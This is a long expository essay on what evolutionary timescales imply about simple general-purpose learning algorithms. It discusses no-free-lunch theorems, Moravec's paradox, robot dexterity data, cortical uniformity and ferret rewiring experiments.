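# What Evolutionary Timescales Imply About Simple General-Purpose Learning Mechanisms

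## How evolutionary time is used as evidence about learning algorithms

Life on Earth is roughly four billion years old. Nervous systems have existed for about a seventh of that time, and the human lineage split from the chimpanzee lineage less than ten million years ago. Biologists, philosophers and computer scientists have used these dates as evidence about how minds work. The long delay before capable learners appeared might mean that learning well is complicated, since evolution would otherwise have produced them sooner. The short time since humans and chimpanzees split might mean that whatever separates their minds is fairly simple.

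Both readings bear on a question Michael Nielsen asked in an appendix to a textbook on neural networks, *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?* Nielsen leans towards looking for one, partly because science has found unexpectedly simple explanations before. In the sixteenth century, only a foolish optimist would have guessed that one set of principles governed the stars, planets and comets, but Newton later found such principles. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky took the opposite view, that a mind is a large society of different mechanisms doing different jobs, and wrote that "the trick is that there is no trick." Evolutionary time is attractive as evidence because it seems to bear on this dispute without anyone first having to understand how the brain works.

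### The terms and the three arguments

An algorithm is a procedure made up of a finite list of steps. The nematode *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons, finds food with an algorithm that Bennett's lecture slides, *The Evolution of Human Intelligence*, reduce to two steps: go forward while the smell of food grows stronger, and turn at random when it weakens. This algorithm steers the worm without changing its nervous system. A learning rule is a procedure that changes a brain or network in response to experience, so that the animal acts differently next time. Fish that learn to push a button for a reward have a learning rule.

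An innate prior is structure or bias, present before any experience, that makes some things easier to learn than others. An essay on artificial general intelligence (AGI), *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, compares the genome to stored code, learning within a lifetime to a training run, and the adult mind to the trained program. In this comparison, the code includes the learning rule and the innate priors but nothing the animal learns afterwards.

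"Simple" means having a short complete description. Mathematicians make this exact with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program in some fixed language that produces a given output. The learning rule has to be short, however large the thing it builds. A human brain has about 100 trillion connections, and a rule that fits on one page could still have set most of them. Despite his optimism, Nielsen does not expect anyone to find a thinking program of under a thousand lines.

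With these terms it is possible to separate three arguments that people often run together.

The argument against a simple general-purpose learning algorithm starts from how late capable general learners evolved and how heavily most animals still rely on instinct. A simple algorithm that could learn anything would help almost any animal, and evolution had billions of years and an enormous number of creatures in which one could have appeared, so the argument concludes that none exists. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued similarly from the time that seeing and moving took to evolve. *Evolution and the structure of learning agents* (Raj, 2012) argues more abstractly that no efficient universal learning algorithm exists, because the structure of any finite learner limits what it can learn efficiently, and only slow evolutionary change or blind search can lift that limit.

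The argument for innate tuning starts from the same long stretch of evolutionary time but draws a milder conclusion, that the time went into accumulating priors. The physicist Eric Baum defended a version of it in *What Is Thought?* (2004). Palermo (2020), in *Book Review*, summarises the book as arguing that most of the learning behind a human mind took place over evolutionary time. On Baum's account, children who seem to learn a language from scratch are mainly attaching labels to computational modules that their genes already bias them to build. Someone can accept all of this and still believe in a simple learning rule, because the rule could be short even if the priors take far more information to describe.

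The argument for a small last step is that the human and chimpanzee lines separated very recently by evolutionary standards, so human brains might be only a minor upgrade to chimpanzee brains. Nielsen raises this possibility but ends up guessing that the most interesting principles lie in what the two species do not share. Because the argument concerns only the difference between the two minds, and not how complicated their shared part is, it is compatible with the belief that evolution tuned innate abilities over a long time.

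### What "general" can mean

A general-purpose learning mechanism is one procedure that acquires competence in many unrelated domains. It cannot do so in every domain. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that any two search algorithms perform identically when averaged over every possible problem. An algorithm that does better than another on some class of problems must do worse on the rest, by enough to cancel the advantage. For example, an algorithm that searches for a peak by climbing uphill does no better on average than one that walks downhill.

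The same holds for learning from examples. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) shows why with a small example. A hidden rule turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range, and a learner has seen that 4 goes to 4, 8 goes to 8 and 11 goes to 11. Asked what 0 goes to, nearly everyone answers 0. But 19¹⁶ rules, about 288 quintillion, fit the three observations, and they divide evenly among the nineteen possible answers. A learner with no prior preference among rules therefore has no reason to pick one answer over another.

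Ebtekar and colleagues then recast the example as evolution. In an infinite population, each creature is hard-wired with one of the possible rules. Each day has one number, and only the creatures that return it survive. After days with 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors handle those three correctly. On the fourth day, when the number is new, one in nineteen of them survives, the same rate as if no selection had taken place. The result changes only if some rules were more common than others in the starting population. Ebtekar and colleagues think this was true of real biology, because molecules can form simple computing circuits, which makes simple functions more common from the start. At first sight, this supports the argument against a simple algorithm, because a simple general learner ought then to have appeared early.

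*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) notes that many people use the no-free-lunch theorems to argue that no general-purpose algorithm exists. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) draws the narrower conclusion that any claim to general learning presupposes a particular distribution of tasks. Only the narrower conclusion follows, because the theorems average over all possible problems with equal weight, and almost all of those problems are patternless noise that no animal has ever faced.

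How broadly a learning algorithm can work depends on how much structure real problems share, and there is evidence that they share a good deal. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) showed that real datasets compress well, whereas randomly drawn ones almost never do. They also gave image-recognition networks tables about airline delays and advertising clicks, rearranged to look like pictures. They proved that the networks would generalise on these data too, although the tables had no spatial layout for them to exploit. A learning algorithm is therefore always general over some class of environments, and that class can be wide. For a brain, the relevant class was the environments its ancestors encountered.

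### The dates

The start of life is the least certain date in the evolutionary timeline. Researchers disagree about the earliest fossils, so they date the last universal common ancestor, the organism from which all living things descend, by comparing genes and calibrating the differences against better-dated fossils. *ATP synthase evolution on a cross-braced dated tree of life* estimates an age of about 4.46 billion years, uncomfortably close to the impact that formed the Moon, and cites other recent estimates as young as 3.42 billion. The first cells must be older than this ancestor. Four billion years is a convenient round figure for how long life has been evolving.

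The evidence for nervous systems is indirect but gives a narrower range of dates. Bennett traces neurons to the early eumetazoans, the branch of animals that includes jellyfish, worms, insects and vertebrates. If that is right, their common ancestor already had neurons. *Ediacaran origin and Ediacaran-Cambrian diversification of Metazoa* dates that ancestor to between 591 and 578 million years ago, considerably later than older genetic estimates. Vertebrates followed soon after. *The hagfish genome and the evolution of vertebrates* dates a genome doubling in their lineage to about 527 million years ago, some ten million years before the earliest known vertebrate fossils.

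*The decline and fall of the mammalian stem* (Brocklehurst, 2024) places the split between the mammal and reptile lineages between 315 and 330 million years ago, but the common ancestor of living mammals lived about 100 million years later. Estimates of the human–chimpanzee split differ. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* gives 5.5 to 6.3 million years, while *Generation Length* points to an estimate of 7 to 8 million, which is based on measured ages of chimpanzee parents and fits the fossils better. *Dentition of the Mugharet El'Aliya Fossil Human Maxilla, Morocco* reports that the oldest fossils most specialists assign to the *Homo sapiens* lineage come from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco and are about 300,000 years old. Writing is much younger, and *Rolling back the origins of writing* (Antiquity, 2024) dates the first proto-cuneiform signs, from Uruk in southern Iraq, to 3350–3000 BC.

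| Event | Years ago | Share of life's history since then |
|---|---|---|
| Last common ancestor of all living cells | 3.4 to 4.5 billion | 100% (taken as 4 billion years) |
| Nervous systems | at least 578 to 591 million | about 15% |
| Vertebrates | about 527 million | about 13% |
| Common ancestor of living mammals | roughly 175 to 237 million | about 5% |
| Human–chimpanzee split | 5.5 to 8 million | 0.14 to 0.2% |
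| *Homo sapiens* | about 300,000 | less than 0.01% |
| Writing | 5,000 to 5,400 | about 0.0001% |

Estimates of how long evolution took to produce general learning depend heavily on the start and end points chosen. For some 85 per cent of life's history there were no neurons for a brain's learning rule to act on, so counting from the first cells exaggerates the delay, unless one thinks, as Baum does, that the early organisation of the genome was part of the work. The end point is just as unclear. Bennett assigns trial-and-error learning to the early vertebrates. If that counts as general learning, it arrived perhaps 60 million years after neurons did, which is hardly late. If general learning requires the neocortex, the layered outer sheet of the mammalian brain, the delay is more than 300 million years. The argument against a simple algorithm depends on something like the longer figure,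 and its supporters rarely defend their choice of start and end points.

### Simple to describe, hard to find

Even if the wait really was long, the weakest step in the argument is the inference that evolution would have produced a procedure early because it has a short description.

*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) cites Baum's very rough estimate that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have ever lived. A program 100 bits long, about as much information as a dozen typed characters, is one of 2¹⁰⁰, or 1.3 × 10³⁰, possible strings of that length. If every creature had been a different guess at the program, evolution could have tried all the strings of about 100 bits on the low estimate, or about 133 bits on the high one. Each further bit doubles the number of possible strings. A program of 1,000 bits is still simple, at about two lines of ordinary code, but there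 are about 10³⁰¹ strings of that length, so blind guessing would never find it unless a great many different strings did the same job.

The number of trials is far smaller for human brains. Shulman and Bostrom put the human population before agriculture at under ten million. Over the roughly 300,000 generations since the split from chimpanzees, that makes at most 3 × 10¹² individuals, enough to try every string of about 41 bits if each one tested a different string.

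Baum made the estimate to show that evolution cannot have worked by blind guessing. It worked by selection, which keeps partial successes. If the 100-bit program is a row of 100 switches, and each correctly set switch makes the animal slightly fitter, then flipping the switches one at a time and keeping each change that helps produces the whole program in about 100 trials. The target is the same and its description is no shorter, but the search is faster because partly correct programs now improve fitness. Baum's own illustration, which Palermo quotes, is a hypothetical method in which the number of trials grows as the fourth power of the program's length. Such a method would need about 10³² trials to find the best program of 80 million bits (Baum's guess at the useful content of human DNA), and evolution may have had that many.

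Small evolutionary steps take relatively few lives but a long time. The formula in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* implies that a mutation that gives its bearers 3 per cent more offspring takes about 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000, if it spreads at all. That amounts to some 77 million lives, far fewer than 10³⁰, and about 19,000 years in a species with chimpanzee-length generations.

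So evolution can easily find a very complicated organ if each small addition is useful, while a simple algorithm with no useful intermediate versions can be nearly impossible to find. This also weakens the argument that the last step was small. A few million years is too short for a long blind search, but an intricate change could still have been assembled from many improvements that spread at the same time. How much could accumulate that way depends on how fast selection works.

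The length of a description depends on the language it is written in. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with *Hamlet*, which can be specified by reproducing every word or, for a reader who already knows the play, with the phrase "Text of Hamlet". Genomes contain similar shortcuts. Baum gives the example of the gene *ey*, which in effect means "build an eye here", so a tiny mutation in its control can move or multiply a whole organ. A general learning procedure might likewise need an immense description in terms of a bacterium's parts, but a brief one in an animal that already has neurons, adjustable connections and a reward signal. If so, the late appearance of general learning would be evidence of when those parts became available, but not of how hard they were to assemble. A very long wait would then be compatible with a simple last step.

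Shulman and Bostrom consider two scenarios. In "Non-hard Intelligence", there are many simple, easily discoverable algorithms, and a smooth path of improvement leads to them. In "Hard Intelligence", workable algorithms are rare and no smooth path exists. This pairing suits their purpose, but it leaves out the possibility that most weakens the argument against a simple algorithm, which is that one exists but no smooth path leads to it.

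### How much a long wait should count

To keep track of this with Bayes' rule, one estimates how probable the observation is under each hypothesis and multiplies the prior odds by the ratio of the two probabilities. The numbers that follow are illustrative, not measured.

Suppose the probability that a general learner arrives late in evolution is 0.1 if such learners are easy to find and 0.5 if they are hard to find. A late arrival then favours "hard to find" by 5 to 1, so someone who began at even odds should end up about 83 per cent confident in that hypothesis.

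The figure of 0.1 assumes, however, that selection favoured general learning the whole time. Shulman and Bostrom give several reasons to doubt this. Brains consume energy and delay maturity. In a deadly environment, an animal may not live long enough for the benefits of better learning to outweigh these drawbacks. Much selection acts on other traits, such as those involved in the contest between parasites and immune systems, and a population can get stuck with a design that no small change improves. If selection for generality was weak until late, even an easily found learner would probably have been slow to appear. Raising the 0.1 to 0.4 lowers the factor from 5 to 1.25, which moves even odds only to about 56 per cent.

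A simple algorithm can also be hard to find. Suppose that a simple general algorithm, if there is one, is as likely to be hard to find as easy. With the original figures, a late arrival then has a probability of 0.3 if a simple algorithm exists, and 0.5 if none does and any general learner is hard to find. A late arrival is therefore evidence against a simple algorithm by a factor of 1.7. With weak selection the factor is 1.1, which is almost no evidence. These calculations also ignore the bias that observers can only look back from a planet where intelligence did evolve.

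The dispute is therefore about what else could have set the pace of evolution. One objection is that selection can choose only among the variants that development produces, so a trait may appear late or suddenly because of how brains grow. Another is that selection can add only so much information to a genome in a given number of generations, and a genome can specify only a small part of a brain's wiring. The last is that a general learner that needs many resources spreads only where conditions vary in ways that reward learning over instinct, so its absence may be due more to how animals lived than to the difficulty of the algorithm.

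## The long evolution of seeing and moving

The best-known argument from evolutionary time comes from robotics. Rodney Brooks made it in "Intelligence without Representation", which he wrote at MIT in 1987 and published in 1991. Most of his colleagues in artificial intelligence began with logic and planning and left cameras and motors for later. Brooks thought this was premature. A retrospective, *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* (2020), quotes the original paper's claim that human-level intelligence was "too complex and little understood" for anyone to divide it into the right parts. Brooks wanted to build simple but complete robots that coped with a real environment, then add abilities in layers, as evolution had. He used evolutionary dates to argue that this was the right place to begin.

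Brooks noted that single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and vertebrates only about 550 million years ago. He dated the immediate predecessors of the great apes to 18 million years ago, humans in roughly their present form to 2.5 million, writing to about 5,000, and expert knowledge to the last few hundred. He assumed that the hardest problems take evolution the longest to solve. Almost all the time passed before there were creatures that could do more than sense their surroundings and move about in them well enough to survive and reproduce, so he concluded that sensing and moving must be the hard part. Language, problem-solving and reason came at the very end, so he reasoned that they must be "pretty simple once the essence of being and reacting are available".

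This conclusion is conditional, because Brooks thought reasoning was a small addition only to a creature that already coped with the world. In a 1997 talk, which the retrospective also quotes, he argued that an insect flies and navigates with just a hundred thousand neurons, so it cannot be doing elaborate symbolic mathematics. If he is right, the machinery for sensing and acting may be another case of something simple to describe but hard to find.

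### Moravec's paradox

Hans Moravec came to much the same ranking by building robot vehicles. *Robots That Rove* (Moravec, 1984) describes the Stanford Cart, which crossed cluttered rooms in one-metre steps while a mainframe computer worked for about 15 minutes on each step. A large room took five hours. Computers of that period already played good chess and solved calculus problems. Moravec wrote in *The Universal Robot* (1991) that, in hindsight, reasoning is "much easier than perceiving and acting". A critical essay, *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, quotes the most famous version of this claim, from Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*. It says that computers can fairly easily match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but that giving them a one-year-old's perception and mobility is "difficult or impossible". Researchers now call this Moravec's paradox.

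Brooks focused mainly on how long evolution took to reach each ability, while Moravec focused on how long selection had been improving it since. In 1984, Moravec estimated that sensing and muscle control had been developing for a billion years, common sense for about a million, and deep thinking, which he called "little more than a parlor trick", for a few thousand.

Moravec argued that the brain uses its neurons far more efficiently for older skills, such as seeing and moving, than for arithmetic. People are slow at sums, but he calculated that a thousand of the brain's hundred billion neurons, rewired as an adding circuit, could add a thousand numbers a second. He thought the circuits for seeing and moving were already about as efficient as that adder, and that a computer could therefore beat people at arithmetic while falling far behind them at sight.

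Moravec (1976), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, used the anatomy of the visual system to estimate how far computers lagged behind human vision. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so Moravec treated what the eye sees as a million-point picture, renewed ten times a second. The visual cortex is about a thousand times as deep as the layer of neurons that performs one simple operation, such as detecting edges. This implies a thousand operations on each picture, or 10,000 a second. A PDP-10, the standard research computer of the day, needed at least 160 seconds for one such operation, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. Moravec then cut this figure by a factor of about ten, because a computer need not apply every operation to every part of the picture, and settled on 100,000.

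The weak point is the assumption that the whole visual cortex computes as intensively as the retina, the only part of the visual system that anyone then understood well. Brooks did not believe that evolution had deeply optimised animals. In *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991), Brooks argued that evolution patched animals together from earlier working systems, and that many of its solutions for intelligence may be "terribly suboptimal". The two people most associated with the argument from time therefore disagreed about what evolution had achieved in that time.

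### What the years were spent on

Brooks counts 3.5 billion years, starting with the first cells. It seems fairer to start with the first nervous systems, roughly 585 million years ago. Bacteria swim towards food, so sensing and acting in the loosest sense are older than neurons, but bacteria do nothing like recognising a face or catching a ball. The table gives the time since each event as a share of both periods.

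| Event | Counting from the first cells | Counting from the first nervous systems |
|---|---|---|
| Vertebrates | 15% | 90% |
| Common ancestor of living mammals | 5 to 7% | 30 to 41% |
| Human–chimpanzee split | 0.16 to 0.23% | 0.9 to 1.4% |
| *Homo sapiens* | 0.009% | 0.05% |
| Writing | 0.00015% | 0.0009% |

Correcting the start date makes every share six times as large. It also shortens Moravec's billion years by about two fifths, because that figure comes from a 1976 timeline that puts the first neuron a billion years ago. The contrast is less extreme as a result, but the order of events stays the same, and about 99 per cent of the history of nervous systems still came before the human line separated from the chimpanzee line.

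Brooks's way of measuring the intervals is a bigger problem. He counts all the time since the origin of life for sensing and acting, but for reasoning he counts only the time since its last precursor, an ape that could already do nearly everything else. If both were measured from the first neurons, reasoning would look far harder to evolve. Moravec (1980), in *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World*, dates imaging eyes and a moderate brain to about the same time as the backbone. By current dates, that is some 60 million years after the first nervous systems, while human reasoning took more than 500 million.

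One could instead measure how long each ability took to evolve from its nearest precursor. By that measure, seeing took about 60 million years from the first neurons, and the human mind took 5.5 to 8 million years from the last ancestor shared with chimpanzees. Seeing still took longer, but by a factor of about ten rather than the several hundred in Brooks's accounting.

The last interval is short partly because later steps reuse earlier ones. Moravec explained in 1976 why building in stages is so much faster. Suppose a device needs 30 yes-or-no choices and works only if all are right. Trying every combination takes 2³⁰ attempts, about a billion. If the device can be built as six parts with five choices each, and each part can be tested separately, the parts take 6 × 2⁵ attempts, or 192. Moravec added a small term for planning the whole, exponential in the number of stages, which here might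 be 2⁶, or 64, for a total of 256. Timing only the sixth part, which takes 32 attempts, would show how much that part added but not how complicated the finished device was.

Human reasoning may be a sixth such part. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* suggests that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill that anyone could learn without the older mechanisms it depends on. If so, we can infer little from its recent evolution about how hard it would be to give reasoning to a machine that lacks those mechanisms.

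Elapsed time is also a poor measure of the number of evolutionary trials, although here the correction helps Brooks's argument. A lineage of a billion small animals that breed once a year, an invented but not absurd figure, would produce about 6 × 10¹⁷ lives over 585 million years. The human line has produced at most 3 × 10¹² since the chimpanzee split, some 200,000 times fewer, although the first period is only about 90 times longer.

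Nobody knows how much of the selection in all those lives acted on seeing and moving. By Moravec's account, brain size barely changed through the amphibian and reptile stages, then rose sharply with the mammals about 100 million years ago. Brain size is a crude measure, and circuits can improve without growing, but it is hard to claim that seeing and moving were improving throughout.

Erdil (2024) offers the best repair of the argument in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*. In this version, a skill is hard to reproduce only if it is old and has been under strong selection the whole time. Simple communication is old, but being good at it is of little use to an animal whose companions are bad at it, which weakens selection for it, and computers easily outdo people at exchanging raw information. Erdil also admits that extra time makes no difference if evolution reached the best design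 early.

Nobody can measure past selection directly, so Erdil proposes using how much people differ after equal training as a rough substitute. Strong selection tends to remove such differences, so large ones suggest that evolution has done little to improve a skill. One mathematician may well be ten times as productive as another, but nobody has a metabolism ten times as efficient as another person's. This would also explain why the paradox is surprising. People judge a task hard when only a few can do it well, so a task everyone can do, such as picking up a cup, seems easy.

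### The record of AI

If older skills are harder, machines should have mastered the newest human skills first and the oldest last.

| Skill | Rough age in the human lineage | When machines became good at it |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | thousands of years | 1950s |
| Chess | about 1,500 years | grandmaster level by 1991 |
| Recognising things by sight | about 500 million years | from 2012 |
| Fluent language | more recent than the chimpanzee split | early 2020s |
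| Walking on legs | hundreds of millions of years | by 2025 |
| Proving famous open theorems | thousands of years | 2026 |
| Handling unfamiliar objects | perhaps 10 million years for tool use | not yet at human level |

The first two rows and the last fit well. So does a striking contrast in AI today. Some systems prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, while robots struggle with a shirt whose sleeve is inside out. In December 2024, Erdil predicted something like this, expecting AI to take over the abstract parts of mathematics, research and software engineering before the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons. Because Erdil made this forecast in advance, it deserves more weight than a pattern picked out afterwards. Moravec seems to have underestimated the paradox, since *The Universal Robot* predicted that robots would be cleaning bathrooms and cooking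 gourmet meals by about 2010.

The middle rows are in the wrong order, however. Recognising objects is one of the oldest skills in the table, yet machines managed it about a decade before fluent language and well before original mathematics, even though Brooks had listed language among the things that are "pretty simple". Walking is also out of place. In Moravec's own timeline, land vertebrates appear hundreds of millions of years before tool use, so walking should be harder for a robot than using its hands, but it has turned out to be easier.

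Brooks's condition has held up even less well. Reasoning was supposed to become simple once a creature could sense and act, but language models learned to write fluently and then to reason without a body. In his 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks grants that they did so without the grounding in experience that everyone had expected them to need. The models may well have inherited the benefits of having a body second-hand, because people with bodies wrote the text they learned from. But that would still mean a machine can learn to reason without first acquiring the older skills, whereas Brooks's main practical point in 1987 was that those skills needed to come first.

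According to *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks. Measuring the brightness of a picture is easy for both people and machines, and predicting share prices is hard for both, but AI researchers seldom discuss such tasks. They focus on tasks where people and machines differ, which are bound to show a negative correlation between human and machine difficulty. This is a good objection to any law covering all tasks, but it has less force against the narrower observation that manual skills have proved harder to automate than theorem proving, because that difference needs an explanation however other tasks compare.

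### Computing power, data and feedback

Image recognition is the clearest case of an ancient skill that machines now have, and the most important one for whether a simple learning algorithm can exist. The breakthrough of 2012 came from deep learning, in which a network of many layers adjusts its connections until its answers match labelled examples. Researchers had largely worked out the method in the 1980s, as *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* notes, but it needed the computing power that graphics processors later supplied. Moravec had blamed slow computers since 1976, and this part of his explanation held up fairly well. He was wrong, though, to the extent that his explanation implied an old skill must need a long list of special tricks. Vision had been evolving for some 500 million years, yet networks learned to recognise objects using a rule that takes a few lines to write down.

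Brooks objects that the networks started with structure their designers had built in. The designers arranged the input as a picture, so that neighbouring points stayed neighbours, and built the early layers to treat a cat the same way wherever it appeared. The design goes back to Kunihiko Fukushima, who modelled it on cells that David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had found in the visual cortex of cats and monkeys. Speech recognition likewise relies on sound filters that telephone engineers based on human hearing.

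These are real innate priors, and Brooks is right that the phrase "end-to-end learning" hides them, but they are very short. Most of the prior for vision fits in one sentence: "Nearby points belong together, and position does not matter." Brooks's third example, language models, is weaker because the word fragments they use and the numerical codes for those fragments are mostly learned from text. The vision example suggests that learning needs a prior, but not one containing hundreds of millions of years' worth of detail.

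For the hands, the main alternative to the evolutionary explanation is that robots have had very little data to learn from. Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest reported robot dataset, which matches video to the commands sent to each motor, came to about one year. YouTube has some 35,000 years of video, but nobody can yet recover finger movements from it precisely enough to train robots.

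The data explanation also accounts for the row that the evolutionary ranking gets wrong. Goldberg writes that simulators are good enough to teach robots to fly, walk and do backflips, so those robots can get as much practice as their developers choose to run. Simulated practice is unreliable for handling objects, because that depends on friction and on tiny deformations where a finger touches a surface, and an error of less than a millimetre can mean dropping a glass. Robots learned to walk before they learned to handle objects, even though walking is the older skill, because they could practise walking in simulation.

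The gap has since narrowed. In *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*, O'Shei (2026) reports that the chip company NVIDIA has collected a million hours of video of people doing tasks, with their heads and hands tracked. That is about 114 years, still roughly a thousandth of Goldberg's figure for text and images. The data also don't include the forces in a robot's joints or the sense of touch.

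Even where data are plentiful, robots need far more practice than people do. Skild AI's S1 learned soccer through more than 140 years of simulated play, after drills modelled on human movement, according to Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI's S1 Learns Soccer Through More Than 140 Years* (2026). A child learns it in a few years. But NVIDIA's robot model GR00T 2 can pick up a new task from five demonstrations, according to Le Fil Robotique's *NVIDIA GR00T 2 transfère des compétences humaines aux robots* (2026). Because the model had already been trained, the fair comparison is with an adult learning a new chore rather than with an infant.

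Brooks thinks most of these projects are collecting the wrong data. A human hand has about 17,000 sensitive touch receptors in its hairless skin, around 1,000 of them at the tip of each finger. In a demonstration from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles and takes about four times as long, although she can still see and can feel the forces in her muscles. People have long had ways to record and replay sound and pictures, but they have never had a way to do this for touch.

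Mathematics may also owe its place in the table to something other than its recent origin. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* proposes that AI improves fastest where it can check its own attempts quickly and accurately, as in chess but not in legal argument. The essay also describes open-ended scientific reasoning as unsolved, which the proofs of 2026 have made out of date, at least for mathematics. But those proofs fit its proposal, because a computer can check a formal proof step by step. Law and mathematics are about equally recent as human skills, so their evolutionary age gives no reason to expect machines to be better at one than the other.

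The shortage of data may itself be a result of evolution, so it does not rule out evolution as part of the explanation. People write down what they have to teach each other, such as algebra and law, which produces an enormous supply of text. Nobody needed to write down how to grip a cup, because every child works it out with hands, sensors and perhaps priors that evolution supplied. The oldest skills would then be the least recorded, and a skill's age and the amount of data about it would predict nearly the same ranking of skills.

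To test whether dexterity depends on a large store of evolved priors, engineers would have to give robot hands a good sense of touch and roughly as much practice as language models get from text. If an ordinary learning method then worked for dexterity, as it did for vision, the long history of hands and limbs would be a poor guide to how complicated the learning has to be. If it failed, the case for those priors would be much stronger than it is now.

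## The rapid growth of the human neocortex

Jeff Hawkins, who designed the PalmPilot pocket computer before turning to neuroscience, bases his argument on how quickly the human neocortex grew, whereas Brooks and Moravec based theirs on how long evolution took. The neocortex is a wrinkled sheet about 2.5 millimetres thick and, when flattened, about the size of a large dinner napkin. Language, mathematics and planning all depend heavily on it. Over the last three million years or so, the brains of human ancestors roughly tripled in size, and most of the new tissue was neocortex. Hawkins thinks this was too little time for several complicated new abilities to evolve, but enough to produce many more copies of something the brain already had. On this view, one learning algorithm, repeated across the sheet, handles sight, hearing, touch and thought.

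### One circuit, many copies

The anatomical half of the argument comes from Vernon Mountcastle, a physiologist at Johns Hopkins University. In the 1950s he recorded from the part of the cortex that handles touch in cats and monkeys. As Douglas and Martin recount in *Mapping the Matrix* (2007), neurons with similar responses lay in columns running from the cortical surface to the white matter. In a 1978 essay, "An Organizing Principle for Cerebral Function", Mountcastle proposed that the whole neocortex consists of such columns and that all of them work in much the same way. In his view, an area is visual because its inputs come from the eyes, and primates acquired more cortex by adding columns, without wholly new types of cell. Hubel and Wiesel had come to a similar view of the visual cortex, where each patch "simply digests what is brought to it".

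Some of the anatomy fits this well. Researchers made narrow cuts through monkey cortex and traced the fibres that died. Douglas and Martin report that the pattern was nearly the same in the first visual area as in the motor area, although no two areas differ more in their cells and function. With a few changes, a simulated circuit based on cat visual cortex could also do the job of an area in the front of the monkey brain that directs eye movements.

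In *On Intelligence* (2004), Hawkins credited Mountcastle with discovering that every region of the cortex performs "a common algorithm". Information Philosopher's *Vernon Mountcastle* objects that Mountcastle claimed only that cortical columns process their inputs similarly. The difference matters because a repeated circuit need not be simple. Copies of a computer chip, for example, are identical, and each has billions of transistors.

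A complete description of a perfectly uniform cortex would consist of a description of one column and the number of copies. Hawkins estimates that a human brain has about 150,000 columns, a number that takes 18 binary digits to write. A third as many columns would take 16, so tripling the cortex adds two bits to the description. We can't infer from the tripling how long the description of the column itself is, and it might take a hundred bits or a hundred million.

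Jacob Cannell's *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015) sets out the most ambitious version of the idea. His learning machine has a prior over the models it could learn, a measure of reward, and a procedure that updates the models from experience. In the brain, he argues, genes supply the learning and reward machinery, a rough layout and a small library of simple circuits. Experience supplies nearly everything else, by his estimate 99.999 per cent of an adult mind. The genome need not describe each of the about 200 million neurons in the first visual area, since a short growth procedure can tile the same module over any area.

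Cannell also gives a central role to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that, on his account, control which parts of the cortex exchange signals. All vertebrates have basal ganglia, so the learning machine he describes is hundreds of millions of years older than humans, and the rapid growth of the human cortex cannot show that it is simple. He separately argues from evolution that solutions with short descriptions are exponentially easier to find. This is true of blind guessing, but not always of natural selection, which can reach a solution with a long description through useful intermediate stages.

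One reader argued in reply to the essay that cortical regions do the same jobs in the same places in nearly everyone, that damage to a region can cause a specific and lasting disability such as face blindness, and that many newborn mammals behave competently straight away. The reader suspected that general learning is a slow fallback for when specialised modules fail. Cannell correctly answered that damage to part of a trained network would also destroy whatever that part had learned, so specific disabilities do not favour either side. Newborn competence is harder to explain by learning, though much of it may come from older parts of the brain. Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* describes a later version by Steve Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, that similarly divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which starts out knowing almost nothing, and a mostly hardwired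 steering subsystem, which sets the learning subsystem's goals and rewards. Any claim of simplicity then applies only to the learning subsystem, and the steering subsystem may be complicated.

Cannell's company declared in *A Decade Later* (2025) that the success of deep learning had validated the essay. Deep learning has shown that short learning rules can produce very capable networks. It is much weaker evidence that the brain uses such a rule, because the networks need far more data than people do.

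### Ferrets that saw with their auditory cortex

If all of the cortex runs the same algorithm, then connecting the eyes to the auditory cortex should produce something like a visual cortex. Mriganka Sur and colleagues first reported such an experiment in 1988, using ferrets, which are born so immature that fibres from their eyes are still growing towards their targets. In newborn ferrets, the researchers removed some of those targets and cut off the usual input to the auditory thalamus, which relays sound signals to the cortex. Fibres from the eyes then grew into the auditory thalamus, which passed their signals on to the auditory cortex.

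A normal auditory cortex contains a one-dimensional map of pitch. *A map of visual space induced in primary auditory cortex* reports that in the rewired ferrets it contained a two-dimensional map of the retina. In *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, Sharma, Angelucci and Sur reported that it also contained clusters of neurons that respond to lines at the same angle, another feature of visual cortex. Single neurons were about as selective for angle as those in a normal visual cortex, but their map was less orderly. The sideways connections between clusters had also changed, to a pattern about midway between normal auditory and normal visual cortex.

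In 2000, Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Sur tested whether ferrets could see with the rewired tissue, which the findings above do not show. They used animals rewired in only one half of the brain. As Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) explains, the researchers trained the ferrets to go left when light reached the normal half and right when they heard a sound, then presented light to the rewired half. A ferret that experienced this light as a kind of sound would have gone right, but the ferrets went left. They could also tell coarse stripes from finer ones, although their vision through this pathway was less sharp than normal.

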